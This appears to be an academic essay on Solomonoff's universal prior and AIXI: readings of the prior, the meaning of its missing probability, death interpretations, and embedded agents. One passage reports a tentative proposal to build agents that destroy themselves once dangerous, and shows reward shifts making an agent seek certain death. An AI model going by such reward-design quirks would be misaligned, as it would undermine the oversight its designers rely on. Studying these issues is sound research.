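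"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. An older defence of AIXI was that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The paper shows that this is true of every policy when the class includes all computable environments, because for any policy, some environments reward following it and punish deviating from it.

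These results are about worst cases, and some settings are safer. In Markov decision processes where the agent can always get from any state to any other, an ideal Bayesian agent whose planning horizon keeps growing approaches the best possible reward. For the general case, Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp modifies AIXI to explore more than is optimal under its own beliefs. Its average shortfall from the best reward still available goes to zero, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But the agent has to try actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous, and, as with Ma and Lee's version of regret, it can meet this standard by falling into a trap.

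## Five readings of the universal prior

Solomonoff's convergence theorem and the results about dogmatic priors hold whatever ξ represents. Researchers have interpreted ξ as an agent's beliefs, the beliefs every rational agent should start from, a description of how worlds come about, a way of combining forecasters, and a law of nature. An objection that refutes one reading may not weaken another.

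### An agent's credence over candidate worlds

Hutter reads w(ν) as the agent's belief that ν is the true environment, and assumes the agent knows that the true environment is among its hypotheses. The player who was 80% confident of sitting at a loose machine is in the same position, with two hypotheses instead of infinitely many. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* likewise assumes that a computable distribution generates the sequence.

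In *Universal Prediction* (2018), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg investigates whether any method of prediction can always learn from its data. He calls this reading of a mixture the classical Bayesian one and points out that it assumes a lot, because the agent believes that one of its hypotheses must be true, however open-minded it is about which one.

A computable agent can't have these credences. Sterkenburg (2026) gives the argument in *Solomonoff Induction*, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a version of it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. If a program can calculate an agent's forecasts, another program can run it at each step and output a bit to which the agent gave a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the agent never learns to predict it, because it never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2.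 Since ξ does learn every computable sequence, no program can calculate its forecasts.

Suppose an agent uses the counting rule, with a prior count of 1 each for coins and blanks. Its first forecast of a coin is 1/2, and the opposing machine, which settles ties with a blank, gives a blank. The forecast falls to 1/3, so the machine gives a coin, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. This cycle repeats forever, producing the lever that alternates between blanks and coins. An agent that keeps separate counts for an empty tray and a full one will learn that pattern, but a different computable sequence defeats it in the same way.

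The usual reply is that ξ is an ideal. Sterkenburg compares it with standards of rationality that people cannot meet but can try to approach. One can limit the number of steps each program runs, forecast from whatever the programs have produced by then, and raise the limit when more computing power is available.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, the forecast ξ(1 | x) is a ratio of two numbers that both rise with the limit, so it can move away from its final value before approaching it, and nobody can tell how far from that value it still is. Second, the agent is computable at every limit, so there is always some computable sequence it fails to predict. It never gains the ability to learn all computable patterns, which was the reason for choosing ξ as the ideal.

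If the agent's real credence is ξ and the approximation is only a tool for calculating, something must make it true that the agent has this credence. We can read a Bayes-adaptive agent's credences from the counts in its memory, and Savage would infer them from an agent's choices. But when an agent runs on a computer, a program determines both its memory and its choices, so neither gives us a reason to attribute ξ to it instead of some computable prior.

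### The one rational prior

If w is only somebody's credence, it's hard to explain what is wrong with a strange credence. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi imagines a person who gives a 50% probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room. Most of us would want to call this a mistake, not a matter of taste. We could do so if the universal prior were the one rational starting point, because updating it on everything we know about rooms and animals would presumably give a far lower probability.

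Sunehag and Hutter argue for this starting point from four principles. An agent has to guess which program is producing a sequence, and its reward depends on both its guess and the true program.

- Computability: the agent must answer with a program.
- Rationality: its choices among bets must be consistent, so that if it accepts each of two bets, it also accepts both together.
- Indifference: at the start, only a program's length and the rewards may influence the choice.
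- Time consistency: the agent must not change its choice when an observation agrees with the program it chose.

Rationality implies that the agent acts on some set of weights over programs, much as in Savage's theorem. Indifference makes those weights depend only on program length, and time consistency means the agent updates them by conditioning on what it observes.

But a program's length depends on the reference machine, and Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that the kind of bias they forbid depends on it too. Matolcsi notes that one can contrive a machine on which "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program.

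Defenders of the prior have one answer to this problem and another to the problem that ξ isn't computable. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that they can't use both, a dilemma that Sterkenburg also discusses.

They respond to the problem of choosing a machine by appealing to convergence. After ten 0s, the prior for one machine may favour another 0 while the prior for a contrived machine favours a 1. But each universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it. Once rescaled into ordinary probability distributions, the priors assign probability zero to the same events. By a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962, their predictions then almost surely converge as the data accumulate, so the choice of machine matters only for a while.

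They respond to the computability problem by approximating the universal prior. Neth points out that an approximation must be a computable probability distribution if anyone is to make decisions with it. Putnam's argument implies that any such distribution gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence. An approximation that uses a different machine or limits the programs differently may give that sequence a positive probability. Two agents using these approximations would then disagree about what is possible, and the convergence theorem would no longer apply to them. A later theorem of Nielsen and Stewart implies that at least one of the agents must give a positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards the greatest possible disagreement.

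Suppose one player uses the counting rule, and a second gives half their credence to that rule and half to strict alternation, starting with a blank. If the lever does alternate, the second player soon becomes almost certain of every result, while the first player's predictions stay near 1/2 forever. The second player gives this lasting disagreement a probability of 1/2 from the start. Both players could claim to be approximating the universal prior, because Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and limits.

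A defender who relies on convergence is therefore left with priors that no scientist or computer can use. If the defender uses approximations instead, the choice of machine may always matter. Defenders could require all approximations to agree about which sequences have probability zero, but then they would have to rule out some computable patterns in advance, which is the kind of assumption they adopted the universal prior to avoid. Neth adds that the dilemma doesn't threaten people who already regard priors as personal. It is a problem only for the claim that one prior is rational for everybody, and it seems to succeed against that claim.

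Some defenders appeal to Occam's razor instead. Solomonoff's predictors assign higher probability to data with shorter descriptions, and his theorem shows that they are reliable, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that this reasoning does not justify the preference. These predictors are exactly the mixtures over computable hypotheses, and the proof that they are reliable assumes that one of those hypotheses generates the data. So the argument establishes only that predictors built on the assumption of a computable world are reliable if that assumption is true.

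The proof doesn't depend on simplicity either. The error bound is proportional to ln(1/w(μ)) for any weights, so an agent that happened to favour a μ with a long description would also learn it quickly. Weights over infinitely many hypotheses must become tiny for all but finitely many of them, so nobody can favour complicated hypotheses in general, but people can still give the most weight to very different hypotheses.

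### Worlds as the output of random programs

The coin-toss definition of ξ can be read literally. On this reading, something really feeds random bits to a universal machine, our world is the output, and the prior probability of a world is the chance that it came about. Sterkenburg suggests that this may be the most natural way to understand what Solomonoff's predictors assume about the source of their data. Konrad Zuse, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others have also proposed that the universe is a computation. According to *Law without law* (Müller, 2019), their proposals match the parts of the computation directly to regions of space and time. The literal reading doesn't need such a match, but it adds a random choice of program.

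Evidence can bear on whether the world is computable. Müller notes that nobody has found a physical system that computes more than a Turing machine can. Quantum computers may be much faster at some tasks, but they compute the same functions. Matolcsi describes a thought experiment by Wei Dai in which we get evidence against computability. Trustworthy aliens tell us that they have a halting oracle, a device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this, so a person whose prior contains only computable worlds apparently has to give the aliens' claim probability zero.

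Yet ξ could predict the oracle's answers surprisingly well. Suppose we ask about 1,000 programs. If we knew how many of them stop, we could run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. A program that contains this number, which takes at most ten bits to write, can therefore reproduce all 1,000 answers. So the answers would favor a real oracle over the best computable imitation by only about ten bits, apart from the length of the imitation's instructions. A million answers would favor it by about twenty. This evidence could slowly persuade someone who already gave the oracle some credence, but no finite record could strictly refute the literal reading, because for every finite record there is a program that outputs it.

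We seem to have no evidence about whether the world's program was chosen at random. If a casino draws its machines at random and 80% of them are loose, an inspector can open a hundred machines and count, but we have only one world to inspect. The literal reading also uses the same ξ as the credence reading, so people who hold either reading expect the same observations, like the two players who disagreed about whether a list inside the lever settled every result. Both expect simple laws of physics because ξ gives short programs more weight, so finding such laws doesn't favor either reading.

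The coins don't even have to be fair. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* describes a theorem that covers other sources of random bits. If we replace the fair coin with one that lands heads two-thirds of the time, and consider all suitable universal machines, we get the same set of priors.

A defender of the literal reading can reply that it explains why the laws are simple, while a credence explains nothing about the world. That is an advantage, but the explanation needs a particular machine and a supply of random bits, which we would then want to explain.

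### A pool of predictors

In Sterkenburg's preferred reading, each ν is a forecaster that gives probabilities for the next bit, and ξ is a rule for combining the forecasts. This reading doesn't assume that any hypothesis generates the data. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* draws the same contrast between taking a hypothesis literally as a description of what generates the sequence and treating the mixture as a "pragmatically effective method of aggregating" predictions.

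After each bit, the rule changes the weights as follows:

new w(ν) = old w(ν) × ν(latest bit | earlier bits) / Z,

where Z rescales the weights so that they add up to one. On the credence reading this is Bayes' theorem, and the weights are beliefs about which hypothesis is true. On the pooling reading the rule only keeps score, so forecasters that did well count for more.

Research on "prediction with expert advice" uses similar rules to predict almost as well as the best of a group of experts, without assumptions about where the data come from. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) observes that the predictors in that field are also mixtures, with weights that depend on each expert's past losses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* uses both vocabularies, describing the mixture as "our rational beliefs" given the performance of each "expert".

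The pooling reading rests on a guarantee about losses. If a forecaster gave probability p to the bit that occurred, its loss is −log₂ p bits. That is zero for a correct forecast made with certainty, one bit for a forecast of 1/2, and more for anything lower. For every forecaster ν in the pool and every finite sequence,

total loss of ξ − total loss of ν ≤ log₂(1/w(ν)).

The proof takes the logarithm of the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x), which also leads to Solomonoff's theorem. Solomonoff's bound applies to an average over the sequences the true environment might produce, while this bound holds for every individual sequence, whatever produced it.

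Suppose the earlier pool, with a weight of 1/33 on "always 1" and 32/33 on a fair coin, has to predict alternating bits. "Always 1" has an infinite loss once a 0 arrives, while the fair coin loses one bit per step, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps. The pool loses about 1,000.04 bits, exactly the most the guarantee allows. A forecaster that had learned the pattern would have lost almost nothing, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because it wasn't in the pool.

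This is the main drawback of assuming nothing about the source of the data. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) recommends a class of models large enough to include the process that generates the data, because otherwise any combination of the predictors in the class "may be useless". Without a true μ, there are also no true probabilities for the forecasts to converge to, and no μ-probability that they converge. Sterkenburg reports that the pool may not settle on the right predictions for a sequence even when one of its forecasters does. For any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other.

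A pool of all computable forecasters seems to avoid the problem of the missing forecaster. If the data follow no computable pattern, ξ may do badly, but then so will every method we could run on a computer. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction similarly, arguing that nobody can prove it will succeed, but that it succeeds if any method does.

Putnam's argument blocks this defence, because the pool of all computable forecasters is not computable. ξ therefore isn't a method if only computable methods count. Levin's larger class of hypotheses, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, does contain its own mixtures. But the forecasts are ratios of these probabilities, and no program can approximate all of them from below. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal method of prediction can exist, and that advice to approximate one amounts to little more than advice to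 consider many hypotheses. The guarantee remains useful for a limited pool that somebody can run. The choice of forecasters is then an assumption about the data, though nobody has to believe that any of them is right.

### A law for what an observer sees next

Physics normally starts with a world and works out what an observer in it will see. The physicist Markus Müller, whose search for natural machines ended in a proof that no stable distribution over them exists, starts with the observer and assumes no world at all. At every moment an observer is in some state, which includes all its memories and current observations, and a finite string of bits x represents that state. The state then grows by one bit. Müller postulates that the chance that the next bit is a equals

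P(a | x) = ξ(xa) / [ξ(x0) + ξ(x1)].

This is the universal mixture's forecast, rescaled so that the two chances add up to one.

Müller insists that P is a chance, not a degree of belief. An insect that crawls across the edge of a table has a large chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too simple to believe anything. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, a rational person who knows the chance of an event matches their degree of belief to it. Müller reverses this and sets the chance of an observation according to how strongly a rational outsider who knew the observer's complete state would expect it.

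The formula depends on a universal machine, and Müller doesn't choose one. His theory predicts only what holds for every universal machine, as long as we keep the same machine throughout. In quantum physics, as he presents it, nature fixes the probability of a result but not the result. He proposes that nature doesn't fix the exact probability either.

That makes P an unusual kind of chance. After a short history, the probability of the next bit can take almost any value, depending on the machine, so there is no single chance for our credence to match, as the Principal Principle requires. The theory makes definite predictions only for long histories. For example, suppose a program can test for some regularity, and a history that has passed the test so far can always go on passing it. Müller proves that the chance of a failure at the next step goes to zero as the record of passes grows, whichever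 machine we use.

He also has to explain why observers seem to live in a world with laws. His main result is that for every computable distribution μ,

P{P(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) → 0 for both values of b} ≥ 2^(−K(μ)).

The outer P is the chance that the observer's history turns out this way. If μ takes 10 bits to describe, the chance that the observer's chances will come to match μ is at least about one in a thousand. By Solomonoff's theorem, the set of histories on which the observer's chances converge to μ's has μ-probability 1. P gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, so it gives this set a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)).

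An observer whose chances match μ can predict well by imagining a simple process that produces μ. Müller identifies this process with what we call the external world. The further back the observer traces the process, the simpler the states it finds, and Müller compares the simplest to the Big Bang.

The bound becomes very small for longer laws. For a law of 100 bits, it guarantees a chance of only about 10^(−30). Müller doesn't know whether an observer's chances will match some computable law with probability one, but he assumes they do for the rest of the theory.

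Other observers pose another difficulty. Suppose Alice's world contains something she calls Bob, and that world's laws make it almost certain that Bob will see the sun rise tomorrow. By Müller's postulate, what Bob will see depends only on his own state, so his chance of seeing a sunrise might be quite different. Müller proves that the two probabilities converge as Bob's record grows, with probability one according to the laws of Alice's world. This is Solomonoff's theorem again, with those laws in the role of μ. The proof assumes that Bob never forgets and keeps acquiring new bits forever. When Bob's record is short, the two probabilities can differ, and Müller calls observers for whom they do "probabilistic zombies". Real observers forget a great deal, and he describes his postulates as deficient because they don't allow for this.

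Müller proposes the theory mainly because it would give the same kind of answer to various questions that current physics doesn't address, such as what a person would experience after a computer began to simulate their brain. He concedes that we can't test such answers directly, but hopes that the theory's success within ordinary physics would give us reason to trust them. This support is weak so far, because the theory mostly recovers general features that physics already has, such as simple probabilistic laws.

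### Comparison with ordinary transition probabilities

Like the universal prior, the casino lever's probability of 0.9 is a weighted average. It combines 0.95 for a loose machine (weight 0.8) with 0.7 for a tight one (weight 0.2). These numbers have a different interpretation under each reading of ξ.

| Reading | What the weight of 0.8 is | What the 0.9 is | Must the machine be loose or tight? |
|---|---|---|---|
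| Agent's credence | The player's belief that the machine is loose | The player's credence in a coin | Yes |
| Rational prior | The belief that any player should start with | The credence that any player should start with | Yes |
| Random programs | The chance that the casino installed a loose machine | The chance of a coin before the casino chose the machine | Yes |
| Pool of predictors | The initial weight of a forecaster that always gives 0.95 | A combined forecast | No |
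| Müller's law | A number in a formula | The chance that the player sees a coin next | No, the theory assumes no machine |

When Hutter calls ξ subjective, the word applies to the weights, and to the 0.9 only because it depends on them. In Müller's theory no number is subjective, because none is anybody's degree of belief. His chances are first-person only in that they are about an observer's next experience. A probability can be about one observer's experience without being that observer's opinion, as in Bacciagaluppi's distinction between what a probability is and what it is about.

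An ordinary transition function could be a chance, the agent's credence, or the credence of a designer or observer. On the credence reading, ξ could be the agent's credence or the designer's, depending on whose weights they are. The literal reading and Müller's theory both make ξ a chance, but the literal reading assigns it to the process that produced the world, and Müller's theory assigns it to the observer's next step. The pool doesn't fit any of the three views of a transition function, because its forecast need not be a chance or anyone's considered belief. If an agent bets at the pool's odds, Savage's theory might still attribute to it a credence of 0.9 in a coin, but it would not follow that the agent is 80% confident that the machine is loose.

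The credence and pooling readings use the same formula for ξ and the same rule for changing the weights, so they give the same forecasts after any data. They differ in what they imply when every hypothesis is false. Suppose the machine is the lever that needs rest, and so is neither loose nor tight. A player who was certain that it was loose or tight believed something false, and updating will not correct this. Someone who pooled two forecasters made no such mistake, and is still guaranteed that the pool will do almost as well as the better forecaster.

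However, the guarantee is not enough for an agent that has to choose actions because, like Solomonoff's theorem, it covers only the actions the agent takes. If a player believes that one of the hypotheses is true, evidence from the left lever can support a hypothesis that also describes the right lever, and the player then has a reason to rely on that hypothesis's forecasts for both. The pooling reading provides no such reason, because a forecaster can have an excellent record on the left lever and be completely wrong about the right lever.

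## What the universal prior's missing probability means

After any sequence of bits, the universal mixture's probabilities for the next bit add up to less than one. Anyone who reads these probabilities as chances or credences has to decide what the missing probability stands for.

### Programs that stop

In *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, the philosopher Douglas Campbell points out that a universal machine that has printed x can next print a 0, print a 1, or never print again, because it has halted or entered an endless loop. The third outcome always has some probability, because some program prints x and then halts, and random coin tosses could produce that program. If a machine prints 010 with probability 0.6, 0100 with probability 0.3 and 0101 with probability 0.1, then it prints 010 and nothing more with probability 0.2.

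Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define this shortfall as the semimeasure loss at x:

L(x) = ν(x) − [ν(x0) + ν(x1)].

With more than two symbols, the bracket includes every possible continuation. In the simplest example given, half the probability is lost at the start. The empty sequence has probability 1, but the sequences 0 and 1 have only 1/4 each, so the loss is 1/2. Nothing more is lost after that. For example, 00 and 01 have 1/8 each, which adds up to the 1/4 for 0.

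No algorithm can find and remove every program that stops printing, because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print a bit on the next one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that removing these programs can also make the mixture's forecasts harder to approximate. The ordinary mixture's forecasts are limit computable, meaning that a program's estimates eventually approach them. If the mixture includes only programs that print forever, its forecasts are not even limit computable on some universal machines.

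Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity. Leike and Hutter, in their work on dogmatic priors, call them a technical trick and write that "nothing hinges on the interpretation". That is true of their theorems, which all use one formula for an agent's value, but the interpretation matters when choosing that formula.

### A chance that the interaction ends

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. An agent chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if the environment produces no percept, the agent can never act again. The missing probability is a chance in the true environment μ, where it is the actual probability of this event, and a credence in the mixture ξ, where it is the agent's estimate of that probability. The same distinction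 applies to the probability of getting a coin from the lever.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how this affects an agent's choices. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise pays 2. A reward at step t counts for 2^(−t) of its face value, so always taking action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 gets a reward at step t only if it has survived t times, which has probability 2^(−t). This policy is worth

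2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

Both actions have an expected immediate reward of 1, but action 2 also puts all later rewards at risk.

An older definition of AIXI's value counted only histories that never end, so always taking action 2 was worth 0, because no agent survives it forever. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent using the older formula turns down a reward of 1 followed by the end and chooses a tiny reward followed by endless zeros. The newer formula counts every reward the agent receives before the end, so always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. With the newer formula, a nearly optimal version of AIXI is also limit computable.

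Martin and colleagues prove that, in the newer formula, death is equivalent to a state in which the agent gets a reward of 0 forever. Death is therefore the worst outcome if all other rewards are positive and the best if they are all negative. In the negative case, an agent that knows its environment will take an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. Subtracting the same number from every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but here it can change the policy because the reward for death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a safety device, by designing an agent to destroy itself once it is capable enough to be dangerous, though they add that such an agent would itself be a risk.

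An agent can't learn from its own death, which biases what survivors believe. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to the perilous environment and to a safe one in which action 2 always gives a reward of 2. Always taking action 2 then has an expected value of 4/3, so the agent starts with action 2. If it survives ten times, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the safe environment, because only one agent in 1,024 would survive that long in the perilous one. This reasoning is correct, but if the environment is in fact perilous, the agent badly underestimates its risk, because the next attempt still ends the interaction with probability 1/2. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that each time an agent survives a risk, its credence shifts towards a version of the environment without that risk.

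Campbell defends this interpretation by arguing that a good predictor should be able to foresee an ending. He borrows an example of a process that prints data on every stable isotope in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208, the last one. A predictor that assumes there will always be another bit can't predict that stop. If the source can stop, the unmodified mixture keeps its convergence guarantee, but a version whose forecasts always add up to one loses it. Campbell adds that no real source of data will last forever.

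Sterkenburg objects that if the theory is supposed to be universal because we can encode anything as bits, then we could encode the end of the world too. After a robot breaks, for instance, its history could continue with blank percepts forever, and no probability would go missing. Conversely, a program that stops after exactly a million bits can be short, and so get a fairly large weight, even if nothing dangerous happens at that point. Campbell gives a good reason to allow for endings, but not to think that programs stop where agents die. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that they do, and in a later note, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says he doesn't find the death interpretation sufficiently justified.

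### A set of possible distributions

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The semimeasure then stands for the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the example that loses half its probability at the start, a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 each have probability at least 1/4, so the probability of a 1 can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. The missing 1/2 is the width of this range, and it represents a gap in the agent's beliefs rather than the probability of any event.

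To choose between actions, the agent needs a single value for each, which Wyeth and Hutter compute with a Choquet integral. Suppose a bet pays three coins if the first bit is 1 and one coin if it is 0. We can calculate an ordinary expected value coin by coin, by adding the probabilities of getting at least one coin, at least two, and at least three. The Choquet integral does the same with the semimeasure. The bet is certain to pay at least one coin, and the semimeasure gives 1/4 to at least two and 1/4 to at least three, so the value is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5. For payoffs f that are never negative but need not be whole numbers, the sum becomes

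∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db.

We get the same value if we give all the missing probability to the worse outcome, since 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. This holds in general for the semimeasures in Wyeth and Hutter's theory, where the Choquet integral of a bounded payoff is its lowest expected value over the set of distributions. An agent that maximizes this integral therefore follows the same worst-case rule as an infra-Bayesian agent.

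Wyeth and Hutter prove that this value equals the standard one if no reward is negative and 0 is among the possible rewards. In that case the worst that can follow is a reward of 0 forever, which is what the standard formula assigns to death. Always taking action 2 in the perilous environment is then worth 2/3 on both interpretations. In their own example, however, the only rewards are 1 and 2, and they note that the Choquet value is then higher than 2/3. The worst continuation pays 1 at every step, so the value is

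Σ 2^(−t) × [2^(−t) × 2 + (1 − 2^(−t)) × 1] = 4/3,

and always taking action 2 becomes the better of the two policies.

Computability slightly favours this interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the Choquet value from below if the utility function is continuous, never negative and can itself be approximated from below. This result can fail on the death interpretation, which requires a utility for each history that ends, because the probability that a history ends exactly at x is a difference between numbers that a program can approximate only from below. Estimates of that difference may go up or down. The advantage is modest, because the known results on approximating AIXI need only the weaker property of limit computability. Being easier to approximate also doesn't make a formula a better account of what the missing probability means.

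Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the loss as ignorance doesn't justify pessimism about it, so the worst-case rule needs a separate defence. One could argue that an agent tends to get worse results where it can't predict what will happen, because it can't steer it either, but this would justify expecting mediocre results rather than the worst possible ones.

### Predictors that fail

On the third interpretation, a program that stops has failed to make a prediction. This suits the reading of ξ as a pool of predictors, which doesn't assume that any of them is true. The missing probability is then the share of the pool's weight that currently comes with no prediction, rather than an objective chance or anyone's uncertainty.

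Solomonoff eliminated the missing probability by rescaling the forecasts at each step to add up to one. Müller's postulate does the same. The example that loses half its probability then becomes a fair coin. In the perilous environment, action 2 becomes certain to give a reward of 2, so always taking it has a value of 2.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) provides some support for rescaling. Suppose every second bit copies the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. The rescaled mixture learns to predict the copies, but the original mixture's probabilities for them can fail to approach 1. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the forecasts for 0 and 1, so the original mixture must fail because some probability stays missing even though the sequence never ends, not because it gives the wrong bit more probability. In this case at least, the missing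 probability is a bad estimate of the chance that the sequence ends. According to *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), the rescaled mixture also keeps the original's convergence properties, so rescaling seems safe for sequences that go on forever.

There is more than one way to normalize the universal prior. Suppose a pool contains two equally weighted programs, one that prints a 0 and then stops, and another that prints 1s forever. Solomonoff's method gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the first bit, because both programs print a first bit. If we instead remove every program that eventually stops, the first bit is certain to be 1. Campbell reports that there is no compelling reason to choose one method over another. He also cites Robert Solovay's objection that every method has an unboundedly large effect on the relative probabilities of some sequence.

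Campbell also objects that a program can approximate the original mixture from below but not the rescaled one. This matters less for prediction, because the forecasts are limit computable either way, as Leike and Hutter show. Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts limit computability wouldn't average over all limit-computable probability distributions, which would leave no probability missing. By a version of Putnam's argument, though, that average would not be limit computable.

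### How the interpretations change decisions

If we lower every reward in the perilous environment by 3, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. Under every interpretation, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 before the change and −2 after it.

| Interpretation | Always action 2 | Always action 2, rewards lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 0 (then −3) | 2/3 | −7/3 |
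| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 1 (then −2) | 4/3 | −5/3 |
| Defect | 2 | −1 |

The preference reverses, from action 1 to action 2, only under the death interpretation. Death still counts as 0, which is now better than anything the agent can get by surviving. The other values all fall by exactly 3, so the preferences based on them stay the same. Someone who accepts the death interpretation can avoid the reversal by giving death an explicit value that changes with the rewards. Wyeth and Hutter's general theory allows any continuous utility function over finite and infinite histories. This includes functions that rank an early end above the worst possible life, which the Choquet integral can't represent because it always treats missing probability as the worst continuation.

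These differences often shrink with experience. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable and never ends, the mixture's loss almost surely approaches zero along the agent's actual history. The three interpretations then lead to nearly the same forecasts for the actions the agent takes, but their forecasts can still differ for actions it avoids, such as jumping off a cliff.

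Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step by staying where it is. Hypotheses with 90% of the weight give no percepts after a jump, and the remaining 10% predict a reward of 2 per step. With the same discounts as before, staying is worth 1. Jumping is worth 0.2 on the death interpretation, and also on the ignorance interpretation if the lowest possible reward is 0. An agent that rescales the probabilities ignores the 90% and values jumping at 2, so it jumps.

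## Agents that are part of the world they predict

An environment model assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions, which it treats as inputs from outside the world. But a real robot is a physical object, and whatever leads it to choose an action may also affect what it perceives next. The probability of a percept "given action a" can then mean two different things, even for one person with one set of information.

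### Can an agent predict its own choice?

Someone who watches a robot in a casino may be 70% confident that it will pull the left lever next. The watcher could have counted the robot's earlier choices or read its program. A designer's π(a | h) is the same kind of probability. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) points out that an outside observer gives every action the same probability when a simple machine tries actions completely at random.

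It is less clear whether the robot can have such a credence while it is still deciding. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it can't. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) quotes a version of this claim, which says that an adequate decision model must not contain "any subjective probabilities for acts". Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

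One argument for this view is that an agent's bets on its own actions don't measure its beliefs. Suppose we offer the robot a bet that pays one coin if it pulls the left lever, and the robot doesn't much care which lever it pulls. It can pay almost a whole coin for the bet and then pull the left lever. The price reflects the robot's control over the lever rather than how likely it thought the pull was. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* accepts Levi's slogan if credences are defined in this practical way, but shows that a trivial extension of the definition makes the slogan false. It concludes that the two sides often disagree only about the meaning of words such as "intention" and "belief". *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a decision as a view of one's own future based on reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what one is likely to do.

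Hájek rejects the slogan in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and suggests many theoretical uses for credences about one's own options. Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, which *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, is one example. The agent starts with a probability for each of its acts. Because acts and states of the world are correlated, these probabilities are evidence about the world, and the agent uses them to work out which act looks best. It then shifts probability towards that act and repeats the calculation until one act has probability 1 or the probabilities stop changing.

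In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi also formulates a weaker thesis, that the agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility. He himself goes further and holds that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its options at all. The weaker thesis is hard to reject, because an agent that had ruled out pulling the lever would have nothing to decide. Calculating the probability of a coin given a pull as a ratio requires slightly more than the weaker thesis, because the probability of a pull is the denominator and so can't be zero.

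### Seeing a pull and making one

Half the machines in a casino are loose and pay a coin with chance 0.95. The other half are tight and pay with chance 0.7. An employee who can tell them apart stops at a random machine, and pulls the lever 80% of the time if it is loose and 20% of the time if it is tight. A spectator, who can't tell them apart, sees the employee pull. The machine is now loose with probability 0.8, so the spectator's credence in a coin is

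ν(coin | pull observed) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9.

If the spectator walks up to a random machine and pulls its lever, the pull is no evidence about the machine:

ν(coin | pull done) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.825.

At a price of 0.85 coins, the spectator should bet on the employee's pull but shouldn't buy a pull of their own. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(a) for an action that someone sets from outside. With s for the hidden cause, which here is the type of machine, the two probabilities are

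ν(e | a) = Σₛ ν(e | s, a) ν(s | a),

ν(e | do(a)) = Σₛ ν(e | s, a) ν(s).

Both 0.9 and 0.825 are the spectator's credences, but both would also be chances if chance processes settled which machine the employee stopped at and whether the employee pulled. The difference between observing and doing is therefore separate from the difference between belief and chance. *Subjective Causality* (2024) proves a theorem like Savage's for agents that choose between interventions. If an agent's preferences meet certain axioms, we can represent those preferences by a causal model, a probability and a utility function. An agent can thus have credences about the effects of its actions even if we assume no objective facts about causes, though the theorem covers only one-step decisions.

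Reinforcement learning normally uses interventional probability, the probability of an outcome when the agent performs an action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains that the field treats an action as a choice of one probability distribution from a family, rather than as a random variable. The problem arises when a single model predicts both actions and percepts.

### Models that take their own outputs as evidence

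Ortega and colleagues study sequence models, which predict the next item in a record and can also generate it. Suppose engineers train one on recordings of an expert who opens one of two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the expert always knows which is which. In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

The model predicts the expert well, but it must now choose a box itself and has no information about where the prize is. It picks one at random and treats the pick as if the expert had made it. It then assigns probability 1 to getting the prize, whichever box it picked, when the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

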